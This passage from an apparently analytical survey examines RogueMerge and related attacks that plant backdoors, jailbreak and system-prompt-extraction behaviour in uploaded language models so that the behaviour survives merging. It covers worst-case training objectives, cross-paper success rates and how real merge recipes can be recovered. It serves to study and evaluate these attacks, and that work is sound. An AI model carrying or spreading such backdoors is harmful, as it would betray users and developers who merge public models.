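Suppose the partners' change has length 0.5 and a random direction. Positive and negative values of x are equally likely, so the average margins remain 3 and 2, and A looks better. The worst change of that length is (0.5, 0). It lowers A's margin to −1, so the backdoor fails, but B's only to 1. An attacker who prepares for the worst case therefore chooses B.

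With two weights, random trials would soon reveal the problem, because A fails in 23% of directions. If the model had 20 weights and only the first affected the backdoor, A would fail in about one direction in 22,000. In d dimensions, a random change typically has only 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so two random directions among *RogueMerge*'s 60 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0001. Random samples would almost never reveal the weakness, but a real partner's change might still point in the damaging direction.

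Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured a similar contrast in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They moved the weights equal distances in random directions and in the most damaging directions they could find, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores barely changed up to a certain distance in random directions and then collapsed, but they collapsed at the smallest distance tested in the most damaging directions.

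*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random changes to a large pre-trained model's weights improve its performance on some task. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these gains, but matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the output scores instead of changing the weights. The gains may therefore come from producing varied answers and choosing among them, so they are weak evidence that random weight changes often affect a particular ability.

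*RogueMerge* rejects random noise because it is nearly at right angles to the attack, but it also treats the partners' effect as small because their task vectors are nearly at right angles to the attack. The cosines measured for real partners partly resolve this tension. They are small, but dozens of times larger than is typical of random directions. A partner could therefore do little damage to the attack for its size and still do far more than random noise of the same length.

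*RogueMerge* also tested versions of the attack trained against random noise, with and without a limit on the noise's size. Both performed poorly. On system prompt extraction, for example, they succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the full attack.

### The RogueMerge objective

*RogueMerge* keeps the average over coefficients but replaces the average over partners with a worst case:

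minimise over Δ: average over c of [maximum over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(θ + cΔ + ε)]

The new symbols are ‖ε‖, the length of the simulated change, and δ, the greatest length the attacker prepares for. For a given task vector and coefficient, the maximum in brackets is the highest attack loss that any change of length δ or less can cause. The attacker looks for the task vector that minimizes the average of this maximum over the coefficients. In the two-weight example, δ is 0.5 and the answer is B. The complete objective also includes terms for ordinary performance in the upload and the simulated merge.

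The formula has the same structure as adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) developed as a defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained image classifiers on the most damaging small change to each picture. In *RogueMerge*, the attacker does the training, to make the malicious behaviour withstand changes that the partners' developers make without intending harm.

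*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) applied worst-case training to the weights instead of the inputs. To improve accuracy on new data, the method searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, then used the method to make ordinary models merge better. They start from the observation that, compared with the uploaded model, a merge changes the weights by:

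ε + (c − 1)Δ

Someone who fine-tunes a model does not know ε, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole expression as an unknown disturbance and train the model to withstand it. This improved the performance of their merged models. An honest contributor who wants a skill to survive merging faces much the same problem as an attacker and can use much the same solution.

*RogueMerge* handles the two parts of that expression separately. At a coefficient of 0.3, the second part is −0.7Δ, so the model loses 70% of its own task vector. That loss is large, but its direction is known, so the attacker can simulate it by sampling coefficients. The worst-case search then only has to cover the partners. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this simulation with the method from Lee and colleagues, jailbreaking success fell by 38.3 points, and with another method that perturbs weights, it fell by 30.3 points.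 Neither alternative was designed for attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a version adapted for attacks would do.

*RogueMerge* also only estimates the maximum, using a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, as Foret and colleagues do. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers trained against large one-step changes could overfit to them and show no resistance to changes found in many steps. A merge could therefore cause more damage than the simulated worst case, even when the partners' change is no larger than δ.

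### Flat regions and their edges

*RogueMerge* claims that its objective leads the task vector to a flat region, where the attack loss hardly changes as the weights move. It argues that this flatness lets the attack survive changes larger than δ. In the two-weight example, B is flatter than A because its margin falls by 2 for each unit of x, while A's falls by 8. At (0.8, 0), beyond the length of 0.5 that the attacker prepared for, B still has a margin of 0.4. At (1.2, 0), its margin is −0.4 and the backdoor fails.

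How far the protection extends beyond δ must therefore be tested by experiment. The handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained stayed accurate for changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that. Performance also collapsed beyond the edges of the regions that Chen and colleagues found. *RogueMerge*'s backdoor likewise weakened when the partners had coefficients of 0.4 to 0.5.

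Survival alone does not show that the region is flat. Suppose a third task vector, C, has a margin of 6 − 8x. It is as steep as A, but its worst-case margin is 2, which is better than B's. Worst-case training can therefore favour a stronger attack as well as a flatter one. *RogueMerge* infers flatness from how well the attack survives and does not map the loss around the merged model, so its results fit either explanation.

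Training against random noise also favours flat regions, but it penalises average curvature rather than the largest curvature. Near a minimum, a random change of length δ raises the loss on average by about ½δ² times the average curvature over all directions, while the worst change of that length raises it by about ½δ² times the largest curvature. If 1,000 of 60 million directions are equally sharp and the others are flat, the worst-case increase is 60,000 times the average one. Training against random noise of the same length would then do very little to remove the sharp directions.

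Some evidence from other settings favours noise. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with 127 million weights while adding random noise to them. It lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning than a model pre-trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. However, the model trained with noise was about 60 times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B and had the noise throughout pre-training. The test also measured general ability, which may depend on many more directions than an attack does.

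### What the bound assumes about partners

In *RogueMerge*, δ limits only what the paper calls the effective part of the partners' change, which lies along directions that affect the attack. The full change can be longer than δ. If it has length 1 and 1% of it lies along a damaging direction, the simulation has to cover only a change of 0.01 along that direction. The attacker chooses δ without seeing any of the partners.

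This depends on the assumptions that the effective part is short and that the part left out does not change how the merged model responds to the attacker's task vector. Small cosines do not establish either assumption, for the reasons given earlier.

The effect of a real merge partner probably falls between that of random noise and the worst case. Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Moving the weights towards the developer's own later version affected safety much as moving them in a random direction did. Fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset narrowed the range over which performance held up. Ten steps of training on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's safety but left its other skills intact. By analogy, a mathematics partner might barely disturb a jailbreaking attack, while a safety-trained partner might come much closer to the worst case.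 Training against the worst case would then be appropriate for a merge with the safety-trained partner but excessive for one with the mathematics partner.

The formula also simplifies merging by treating the attacker's coefficient and the partners' change as independent, although both depend on the number of models in simple averaging. It does not represent methods such as DARE, which drop entries from the attacker's task vector. Experiments show that the attack works under such methods, but this does not follow from the objective.

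### What each part contributes

*RogueMerge* adds the parts of the attack one at a time on LLaMA-3-8B, with task arithmetic as the merging method. The table gives success rates in per cent. Familiar prompts are new prompts from the same source as the attacker's training examples, and the other prompts come from different sources.

| Version | Jailbreaking, familiar prompts | Jailbreaking, other prompts | System prompt extraction, familiar prompts | System prompt extraction, other prompts |
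|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 18.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Plain training | 4 | 41.7 | 10 | 13.5 |
| With simulated merges | 42 | 61 | 63 | 71.5 |
| With simulated merges and prompt variation | 76 | 67.7 | 78 | 78 |

On familiar prompts, plain training barely made the merged model easier to jailbreak, while training against simulated merges raised the jailbreak success rate from 4% to 42%. The same sequence under TIES was 3%, 57% and 92%, so the pattern does not depend on task arithmetic.

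The row for simulated merges combines the worst-case search with sampled coefficients and a set of ordinary examples that protects the model's usefulness. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from preparing for unknown partners. The *MergePrint* results suggest that scaling down the task vector might account for much of the gain. The poor results with random noise are evidence against this if those versions also sampled coefficients, which *RogueMerge* does not specify.

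*RogueMerge* calls simulated merges and prompt variation "essential and additive". But the table has no row for prompt variation without simulated merges, so it can't show whether prompt variation helps on its own. The comparison also leaves out backdoors, so each part's contribution to their survival is unknown.

### New prompts and the theorem

An attack can survive the merge and still fail because a user words a request differently. *RogueMerge* handles this problem separately, adding a worst case over prompts to the one over weights. The attacker has a limited set of examples and considers every distribution of prompts within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it. This distance measures how far the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The prompts move as embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text, while the target answers stay fixed.

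The exact worst case is too expensive to calculate for a large language model, so *RogueMerge* approximates it:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + ρ × average sensitivity to small changes in the prompt

Prompt variation helped mainly with prompts close to the attacker's own. In the table, it added 34 points to jailbreaking on familiar prompts but only 6.7 on the others, where simulated merges had added 19.3. Many attacks on unfamiliar prompts may therefore have failed because the backdoor did not survive the merge. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the familiar prompts in a separate test, prompt variation added 20 points if the rewording assigned the model a role and 27 if it turned the request into a question.

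The theorem in *RogueMerge* concerns this approximation. It gives the following limit on how quickly the error can grow:

error = O(ρ^(1+k) + ρν^k)

Here ν is the size of the small change used to estimate the sensitivity, and k describes how smoothly the slope of the loss varies with the prompt. If the slope changes at most in proportion to the change in the prompt, k is 1 and the error is of order ρ² + ρν. Halving both ρ and ν then cuts this bound to a quarter.

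The theorem holds for one fixed model. It does not involve δ, the partners or the range of coefficients, so it does not show whether the attack survives an arbitrary merge. Even for that fixed model, it shows only that the approximation is close to the true worst case when ρ and ν are small, not that the worst-case loss is low. *RogueMerge* notes that a small ρ does not explicitly model large shifts in the prompts.

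Existing guarantees that cover any change to the weights are too weak to help. Chen and colleagues prove one for a model's average score when random noise is added to its weights. In their example, Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 90% under noise with a total length of about 250, but for a change in an arbitrary direction, the guaranteed score falls below 50% at a length of 0.004. Changing 60 million weights by 0.0001 each gives a length of 0.77. The same mathematics would apply to an attack's success rate, but it would guarantee practically nothing for changes as large as those in a real merge.

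## Whether claims of robustness to any merge hold up in other tests

Papers that propose attacks on merging often claim that the attacks work almost regardless of the merge. *BadMerging* calls its attack "agnostic to different merging settings", and Yuan and colleagues write that a merged model inherits their backdoor when a user merges the uploaded model "with any other models". An attack is merge-agnostic if it works whatever the merge recipe. Later papers have rerun several of these attacks, usually to compare them with a new one, and some of the results are very different from those in the original papers.

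### The same attacks in different papers

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the methods and tasks in each test. The partners listed do not include the attacker's own model.

| Attack | Tested by | Model | Partners | Methods | What counts as success | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | *BadMerging* | CLIP | five, other image tasks | five | picture with the patch gets the target class | 89.2–99.5 |
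| BadMerging | Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | two, text classification | four | model outputs "merging" | 0 |
| LoBAM | Yin and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | five, other image tasks | four | picture with the patch gets the target class | 71.4–100 |
| LoBAM, enlarged 2 times | Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | two, text classification | four | model outputs "merging" | 0–0.4 |
| LoBAM, enlarged 3.5 times | Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | two, text classification | four | model outputs "merging" | 100 |
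| LoBAM | *RogueMerge* | Llama-3-8B | three: mathematics, multilingual questions, medicine | four | output contains a set web address | 6–73.7 |
| Merge Hijacking | Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | two, text classification | four | model outputs "merging" | 91.8–100 |
| Merge Hijacking | *RogueMerge* | Llama-3-8B | three: mathematics, multilingual questions, medicine | four | output contains a set web address | 0 |

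The ranking of the attacks also differs between tests. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, Merge Hijacking beat LoBAM by more than 90 points when both attacks were enlarged twofold. In *RogueMerge*, LoBAM did better than Merge Hijacking under every method.

### BadMerging on image models

The most informative retest is in *Backdoor Vectors*, whose authors adapted the original BadMerging code and averaged their results over five target classes. They used two datasets as the attacker's task, CIFAR100 and ImageNet100, and measured on-task success:

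| Partners | Method and coefficient | Model | CIFAR100 (%) | ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five, different tasks | task arithmetic, 0.2 | ViT-B/32 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| five, same task | task arithmetic, 0.2 | ViT-B/32 | 34.9 | 97.0 |
| nine, same task | task arithmetic, 0.1 | ViT-B/32 | 27.3 | 84.0 |
| nine, same task | TIES, 0.1 | ViT-B/32 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| nine, same task | task arithmetic, 0.1 | ViT-L/14 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
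| nine, same task | task arithmetic, 0.1 | ConvNeXt | 11.0 | 4.0 |

The first row supports the original claim for merges of models trained on different tasks, even at a coefficient below the usual 0.3. The second row differs only in the partners' tasks. With CIFAR100, that change cut attack success by 65 points, so partners trained on the attacker's own task can remove most of the attack's effect without extra dilution.

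*BadMerging* reported success above 90% in same-task merges, but its attacker expected such a merge and fitted the patch to a clean model for that task. *Backdoor Vectors* defines this kind of trigger as a patch fitted to the base model. If it used that definition throughout, the lower rows measure an attack prepared for the wrong kind of merge, and the two papers do not contradict each other.

The model alone does not explain the near-zero results for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model. Yin and colleagues reran BadMerging on it with full fine-tuning and five partners from other tasks, and the attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures. *Backdoor Vectors* suggests that the size of the patch may matter, because ViT-L/14 divides a picture into smaller squares than ViT-B/32 does. That could weaken the attack enough for same-task partners to eliminate it, but nobody has tested this by varying the patch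 size.

The same paper also proposes a stronger attack that combines several versions of a backdoor into one. In the merge of ten CIFAR100 models, this attack raised the success rate from 27.3% to 97.2% on ViT-B/32, but reached only 32.2% on ViT-L/14.

### What low-rank adapters explain

The type of fine-tuning is the only possible reason for the differences between papers that has been tested directly. Yin and colleagues kept the BadMerging attack and the merge the same but replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, which roughly halved on-task success. Across four merging methods and three groups of tasks, the LoRA version's on-task success ranged from 10.2% to 65.7%. It was lowest under AdaMerging in all three groups, although the original attack had exceeded 99% under that method. An attacker without the computing power for full fine-tuning therefore cannot rely on the attack working under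 any merging method, as claimed, even on the kind of model it was designed for.

However, LoRA doesn't explain the failures on language models. Yuan and colleagues used LoRA for every attack, and an ordinary backdoor still worked every time before merging. Their own attack and the one in *RogueMerge* both use LoRA and succeed in their authors' tests.

### Two different zeros

BadMerging and Merge Hijacking both score 0% on language models in another team's test, but for different reasons. BadMerging was tested without its trigger search and had already failed before the merge, so its score is almost no evidence about whether it survives merging. Yuan and colleagues argue that its training method, which is built on image features, does not suit the architecture of a model that generates text. They had replaced those features with the activations of the model's last layer, and the resulting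 upload also scored only 54.6% on its advertised task, compared with 80.8% for a clean one.

*RogueMerge* leaves BadMerging out of its comparison because BadMerging's mechanism does not fit generated text. Three of *RogueMerge*'s authors also wrote *BadMerging*, so they were well placed to judge this.

Merge Hijacking, by contrast, worked every time in the uploaded model that *RogueMerge* tested and failed only after merging. The architecture cannot be the cause, because both papers used Llama-3-8B. Both also tested task arithmetic and DELLA, and the attack had originally succeeded at least 95% of the time under these two merging methods. Dilution is also an unlikely cause, because the default coefficient in *RogueMerge* is 0.3, close to the 0.33 from an equal split among three models, and Yuan and colleagues still saw high success at 0.2.

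### Scoring, tasks and tuning

*RogueMerge* attributes the collapse to the need for an exact output. In both papers the attack must produce a fixed text, but that text is a single word in one and a web address in the other, and a web address usually takes several tokens. Yuan and colleagues themselves found that longer targets lower success.

Strict scoring cannot be the whole explanation, though, because LoBAM had to produce the same web address and did so on up to 73.7% of inputs. Merge Hijacking was also weaker than LoBAM at jailbreaking, where a classifier accepts any harmful answer. Averaged over four methods, Merge Hijacking raised compliance with familiar harmful prompts from 2% to 3.8%, while LoBAM raised it to 18.5%. Neither attack was designed for jailbreaking, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between backdoors.

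The success criterion can still change how large one attack's advantage over another looks. On system prompt extraction under TIES, the *RogueMerge* attack beat LoBAM by 80% to 46% when the attacker had one attempt. With five attempts, its lead narrowed to 91% against 79%.

The advantage also depends on the type of attack. In prompt injection, text in the input tells the model to drop its instructions and follow others. Here the new attack averaged 48.3% on familiar inputs, Merge Hijacking 43.3% and plain fine-tuning 42.8%, against 29.5% with no attack. *RogueMerge* attributes the small gap to the base model, which often cannot solve the injected task even when it follows the injected instructions.

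Harder tasks and stronger partners remain plausible causes of Merge Hijacking's collapse. *RogueMerge* trained each partner on 20,000 examples instead of 500, used three partners instead of two, and chose tasks that often call for long answers. It also gave the attacker one auxiliary dataset instead of four, although Yuan and colleagues found that one was enough for about 87% success in their own merge. All these conditions changed together, so the published results don't separate their effects. Requiring the model to generate answers does not necessarily defeat the attack by itself, since the attack mostly worked on mathematics and programming problems when Yuan and colleagues merged their backdoored model with public ones.

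Tuning is another plausible cause. *RogueMerge* kept the rival attacks' original settings, except that it searched for a suitable enlargement for LoBAM. Merge Hijacking had worked well only within a narrow range of enlargements, and a value chosen for models trained on 500 examples could easily be wrong for models trained on 20,000. This difference might explain why the order of the two attacks reversed. *RogueMerge* reports that further tuning brought only marginal gains, but gives no figures.

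Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM with two enlargement values, both below the range that the LoBAM paper searches on image models. The larger value already ruined the upload, so the low values do not explain LoBAM's poor performance. *RogueMerge* found the same weakness. Its LoBAM upload scored 71% of the base model's result on following instructions, while a clean upload scored 226%. Because two teams using different tasks and data found that LoBAM damages a language model's advertised skill, this is the best-supported negative result among the comparisons.

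### Stated and tested ignorance

*BadMerging*, Yin et al. and Yuan et al. all state that the attacker does not know the partners or the merging algorithm. The meta-review printed with *RogueMerge*, by the programme committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, therefore misdescribes their threat models when it says that earlier attacks "assume known merging configurations".

The remark has more force if it is about how researchers developed and tested the attacks. A paper may say that the attacker does not know the merge recipe, but researchers test that assumption only when they fix the attack first and then try it on recipes they did not use to tune it. A paper can state the assumption without testing it, because the researchers see the merged model's results while they are still choosing the attack's settings.

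Merge Hijacking is the clearest case. Yuan and colleagues chose the scaling factor that gave the best balance on a merge of three tasks, then took their main Llama-3-8B results from the same three tasks. Part of their attack also drops entries by size in much the same way as DELLA, one of the four merging methods they tested. Their DARE merges dropped only 20% of entries, well below the 90% that Yu and colleagues found harmless, so they were a mild test of random dropping.

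Results on other base models test some of what an attacker may not know. On Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 89.2% to 100% of inputs, apparently with the same settings. But the three success rates under Model Breadcrumbs are identical to the decimal for the two models. This looks like another copying error, so at least one set is doubtful.

LoBAM's procedure is better in principle, because it chooses the enlargement with a search based only on the size of the upload's weights, so the attacker needs no merged model. However, working through the search step by step shows that it ends at the same value for every upload whose weights grow with the enlargement. That value depends only on the limits that Yin and colleagues set by hand, and the lower limit is close to the enlargement at which the attack's success levelled off in their own test merges.

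*RogueMerge* also set the strength of its simulated interference separately for each type of attack, and compared different strengths using task arithmetic. Its results under five other merging methods and with other partners do test whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't know the merge, though the attack's own authors designed that test. The backdoor was less successful on some other base models. Success on familiar inputs fell from 100% on LLaMA-3-8B to 73% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and success on all inputs was 79.2% on Qwen3 and 100% on Granite 3.3. However, the attacker knows the base model and could tune the attack for it, so these drops do not weaken the claim that the attack works with unknown recipes.

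By this standard, BadMerging has the strongest support, at least for merges across different image tasks. *BadMerging* tested one malicious model with partner tasks it was not built for, and *Backdoor Vectors* confirmed the on-task result at another coefficient. *Backdoor Vectors* also found a limit in same-task merges that the original paper did not find.

### What a fair test would require

In a fair test, the attack's designers would tune it on any merges they liked and hand over a finished model. A separate group would then draw recipes at random from merges that people have published, keeping each recipe's original method, settings and coefficients. The attacker's model would replace one model with the same advertised skill, and the partners would come from other developers. Rival attacks would go through the same procedure, and their own designers or another neutral group would tune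 them within an equal budget. The test can run offline on downloaded models, so nobody has to publish a malicious one.

Each merge would also need a control merge, with an ordinary model in place of the malicious one. Without it, a broken merge could be mistaken for a failed attack, and jailbreaks that would succeed without the malicious model could be mistaken for the attacker's work. The testers would first check the uploaded model on its advertised task and count it as a failure if it did badly. LoBAM at the larger enlargement would have failed this check. For methods that drop entries at random, the testers would repeat the merge with several random draws.

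The number of recipes matters more than the number of prompts. If an attack works in all of six recipes drawn at random, the test still cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% across all recipes, because at that rate six successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 recipes without a failure. *RogueMerge* covers more than 170 merged models, but this calculation does not apply to them because they are variations on a few recipes that its authors chose rather than drew at random.

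Evaluations should report the success rate for each recipe as well as the average. An average of 90% could come from an attack that works on 90% of inputs in every merge, or from one that works on every input in nine merges and on none in the tenth. Only the first attack could reasonably be called merge-agnostic, and the merge in which the second attack failed would be the most useful one to study.

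## How people merge public models in practice

A fair test needs merge recipes that people have used. Such recipes are available, mostly on Hugging Face, and an attacker can study them as easily as a tester can.

### How many public models are merges

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. It is hard to tell how many of these are merges, because uploaders describe a model's ancestry voluntarily and the platform does not check what they write.

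The most detailed count covers language models in January 2025. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) kept 317,133 models that had a task label and a configuration file, which lists a model's technical settings. They searched each model's settings, tags and name for words such as "merge", "fusion" and "passthrough", and could work out how developers had made 150,044 of them. Of these, they classed 13,641 (9.1%) as merges, 68% as fine-tuned models and 20% as quantized models.

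That share probably overstates how common merges are. When Ajibode and colleagues trained a classifier to label the remaining models, the number of models in lineages with only fine-tuning rose from 13,668 to 79,062, while the number in lineages with only merging rose from 6,150 to 6,443. The unlabelled models therefore seem to include few merges, which would put merges closer to 4% of the whole collection.

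A keyword search can also both overcount and undercount merges. Developers sometimes write "merged" when they have folded LoRA weights back into the base, which involves no second model. The search also misses merges that have no tags and whose names don't suggest merging. The snapshot holds 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows that an Excel sheet has below a header, so it may be incomplete.

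In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models of all kinds and likewise described merges as "considerably more rare" than other derived models.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that merging on Hugging Face is about 35 times more common for language models than for computer vision models. *BadMerging*, the attack with the strongest support, therefore targets computer vision models, which people seldom merge on Hugging Face. The figure does not cover other sites where people share image-generation models, so merging may be more common there.

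### Which base models people use

An attacker has to build on a base model that people who merge models will use, and public data narrow the choice. Horwitz and colleagues mapped models by their declared parentage, and one family in the map contains 17,500 models connected to Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. *Model Merging* (2026) used 27 models in its experiments on automated merging, all of them fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B from Hugging Face, and describes this choice as common practice in the community.

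Popular base models change, however. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), a large study of merging with public models, uses versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3. A backdoor in a model built on last year's most popular base might survive merging, but nobody might want to merge that model. A count of merges by base model would show how many bases an attacker has to cover, but these studies do not give one.

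### What published recipes contain

Many people who merge models use MergeKit, an open-source library. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reports that the library has been used to merge thousands of models. The user writes a short text file that names the models, the method and its settings. The library then does the arithmetic, and can run on a laptop without a graphics card.

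Goddard and colleagues wanted merge recipes to be easy to share and adapt. A web version of their tool offers ready-made examples and uploads the finished merge to Hugging Face, so a beginner can merge models without writing a recipe. If many people start from these examples, they are a good guide to the settings that will be used to merge an attacker's model.

A few popular libraries produced many of the merges that Horwitz and colleagues examined. These libraries typically list the parents in the model card, the page that documents a model. Merges are therefore probably better documented than Hugging Face models in general, of which fewer than 30% name a parent. Horwitz and colleagues report that over 60% of models have no card, but Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. A complete recipe also includes the merge's coefficients, and neither study reports how many merges come with them.

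Bin Adil and Aamir examined two merges whose makers published all the details. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B by spherical interpolation. The two main parts of each layer are the attention weights, which relate words to one another, and the MLP weights, which process each word separately. The proportions of the two models change from layer to layer, in opposite directions for the two parts. In the first layer, one model supplies all the attention weights and the other supplies all the MLP weights, and in the last layer this is reversed. Averaged over the layers, each model contributes half.

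Monarch-7B combines three models with DARE's random dropping and TIES's sign election. Its maker dropped 40% of the entries and gave the models coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

The table compares these recipes with two that Hitit and colleagues used. They merged 2 to 12 public models at a time, with settings they chose beforehand.

| Merge | Models | Method | Each model's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
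| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | 2 | spherical interpolation | 0 to 1, depending on the layer; 0.5 on average |
| Monarch-7B | 3 | DARE with sign election | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| Hitit and colleagues | 2 to 12 | task arithmetic | 1 |
| Hitit and colleagues | 2 to 12 | TIES | 0.05 with two models, 0.008 with twelve |

An attacker who prepared for coefficients of 0.25 to 0.4, the range tested in *RogueMerge*, would have been right about Monarch-7B and wrong about the rest. A wrong guess does not always hurt the attacker. At a coefficient of 1, the backdoor enters the merge at full strength, although so do up to eleven partner models. At 0.008, TIES would probably erase a backdoor, but it also erases nearly all other changes to the base model. Hitit and colleagues found that their TIES merges performed about as well as the base model.

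They also tested Model Stock, a method that none of the three main attack papers covers. It moves from the base model towards the average of the fine-tuned models, and the distance depends on how similar those models are:

merged weights = base weights + t × (average of the task vectors)

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

Here N is the number of models and θ is the average angle between their task vectors. With three models and a cosine of 0.04, t is 0.11 and each model's coefficient is about 0.04. With a cosine of 0.9, t is 0.96 and the coefficient is 0.32. An attacker who knew that someone would merge three models with Model Stock would still have to guess how similar the partners are to one another.

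### Related partners

Models that people merge in practice can be far more alike than those in the attack papers, whose task vectors are nearly at right angles. Bin Adil and Aamir report that two of the three models in Monarch-7B have task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. All three belong to one family of fine-tuned models.

The similarity increases the partners' combined effect on a merge. If the two models are the ones with coefficients of 0.36 and 0.34, and their task vectors have equal length, their combined change is 0.70 of that length, compared with 0.50 if the vectors were at right angles. An attacker who supplied the third model would face more interference than expected from the usual argument.

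However, the attacker would benefit if both models descended from the attacker's own. If each had inherited the backdoor in full, its total coefficient in the merge would be 0.70, and even the ordinary backdoor in the earlier worked example survives at that level.

### Recovering unpublished coefficients

An outsider can often work out the coefficients of a merge that lists only its parents. In most methods, the merged weights are close to a weighted sum of the parents' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model, about half a million numbers for each type of weight, and look for the shares that best reproduce the merged model:

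merged model's samples ≈ share 1 × parent 1's samples + … + share N × parent N's samples

Fitting this directly gives noise, because the parents are nearly identical to their base and therefore to one another. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 solves the problem, because the fit then depends only on the differences between the models. If the base is on the list, these differences are the task vectors.

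For Monarch-7B, the method gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, it reproduced the layer-by-layer changes in the attention weights with a correlation of 0.999. It reads samples of 100 to 300 megabytes from each new model instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes.

The method needs the right list of parents. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out Monarch-7B and listed only earlier ancestors, one of them received a share of 0.44, which reflects shared ancestry rather than a choice anyone made.

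Two recovered recipes are too few to show what is typical. Someone could recover hundreds more in the same way, and these would be a much better guide to coefficients than the "common range" that attackers assume in *RogueMerge*. The same recipes could also be used in a fair test.

### How mergers choose partners

The metadata used in the ecosystem studies can show which models people merged, but not why they chose them. People probably use benchmark scores to choose. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. If such a merge lists its parents, others can try to repeat its success by starting from the same models.

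Popularity and reputation probably also affect which models people choose. A small group of models on Hugging Face have a DOI, a permanent identifier that their uploaders requested. Laufer and colleagues found that people download these models 29 times as often as others. They suggest that a DOI may make a model look more trustworthy, or that people prefer models that are already popular and well documented, and either would put an unknown uploader at a disadvantage.

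Most uploaded models have few descendants of any kind. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs in which one model is a fine-tuned version of another, but only 40,922 chains of two fine-tuning steps. A fine-tuned model therefore has, on average, about 0.2 recorded fine-tuned versions of its own.

A rough calculation for merging gives a similar result. If each of the 13,641 merges in the January 2025 count had three parents, there would be about 41,000 parent slots for 317,133 models, or one for every eight models. Popular models fill many slots each, so the typical upload fills none. An attacker can do better than average by uploading a model that performs well on a task people want, but has to compete with everyone who is honestly trying to do the same.

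People who merge models also have good reason to be selective. For each base model, Hitit and colleagues merged random selections from twelve public models, many of which had overlapping or conflicting purposes. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%.

Merging models that complement each other can give better results. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the medical model scored 33.1 and the chat model 46.4. Merging them by linear interpolation gave a score of 48.4, by spherical interpolation 48.0, by TIES 45.0, and by DARE with sign election 41.2. The simple methods did best in both studies, which suggests that someone who compares methods before merging may well choose a simple one.

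### The Japanese mathematics model

The Japanese mathematics model that Zhang and colleagues cite is the best-known case of deliberately choosing which models to merge. Takuya Akiba and colleagues built it from strangers' uploads, which shows that serious researchers use such models when the skills fit.

Akiba's team found the recipe by evolutionary search. According to Goddard and colleagues, the team could search for the best mixture of the models' weights, or leave the weights unchanged and search for the best path through layers taken from different models. The resulting EvoLLM-JP models matched or outperformed the best models at the time.

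Suppose an attacker had uploaded a strong Japanese model before the project began. The attacker could reasonably have guessed that someone would want to add another skill to it, such as mathematics, and that any partner model would share its base. But the search set the coefficients, so even Akiba's team did not know them in advance. With a path through the layers, the attacker would have faced the same uncertainty as with layer stacking.

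The attacker's model would also have needed a place on the list of candidates. A search that tests recipes automatically can handle more candidates than a person can compare by hand, but a model on the list may still not be chosen. If a search started with 27 candidates, as in *Model Merging*, and kept three at random, each would have a one-in-nine chance of being kept. A model that raises the merged model's scores would have a better chance.

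### Merges built from other merges

Once a model is in a merge, people who never chose it can end up using it. Horwitz and colleagues traced more than 314,000 models and found that 96% of vision models descend directly from an original base model, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models are at least five steps from their base.

Repeated merging accounts for some of these long lineages. Using only labels from the models' own files and names, Ajibode and colleagues identified 292 models in lineages that go from fine-tuning to merging and then repeat both steps. With the labels their classifier predicted, at least one lineage contains five merges.

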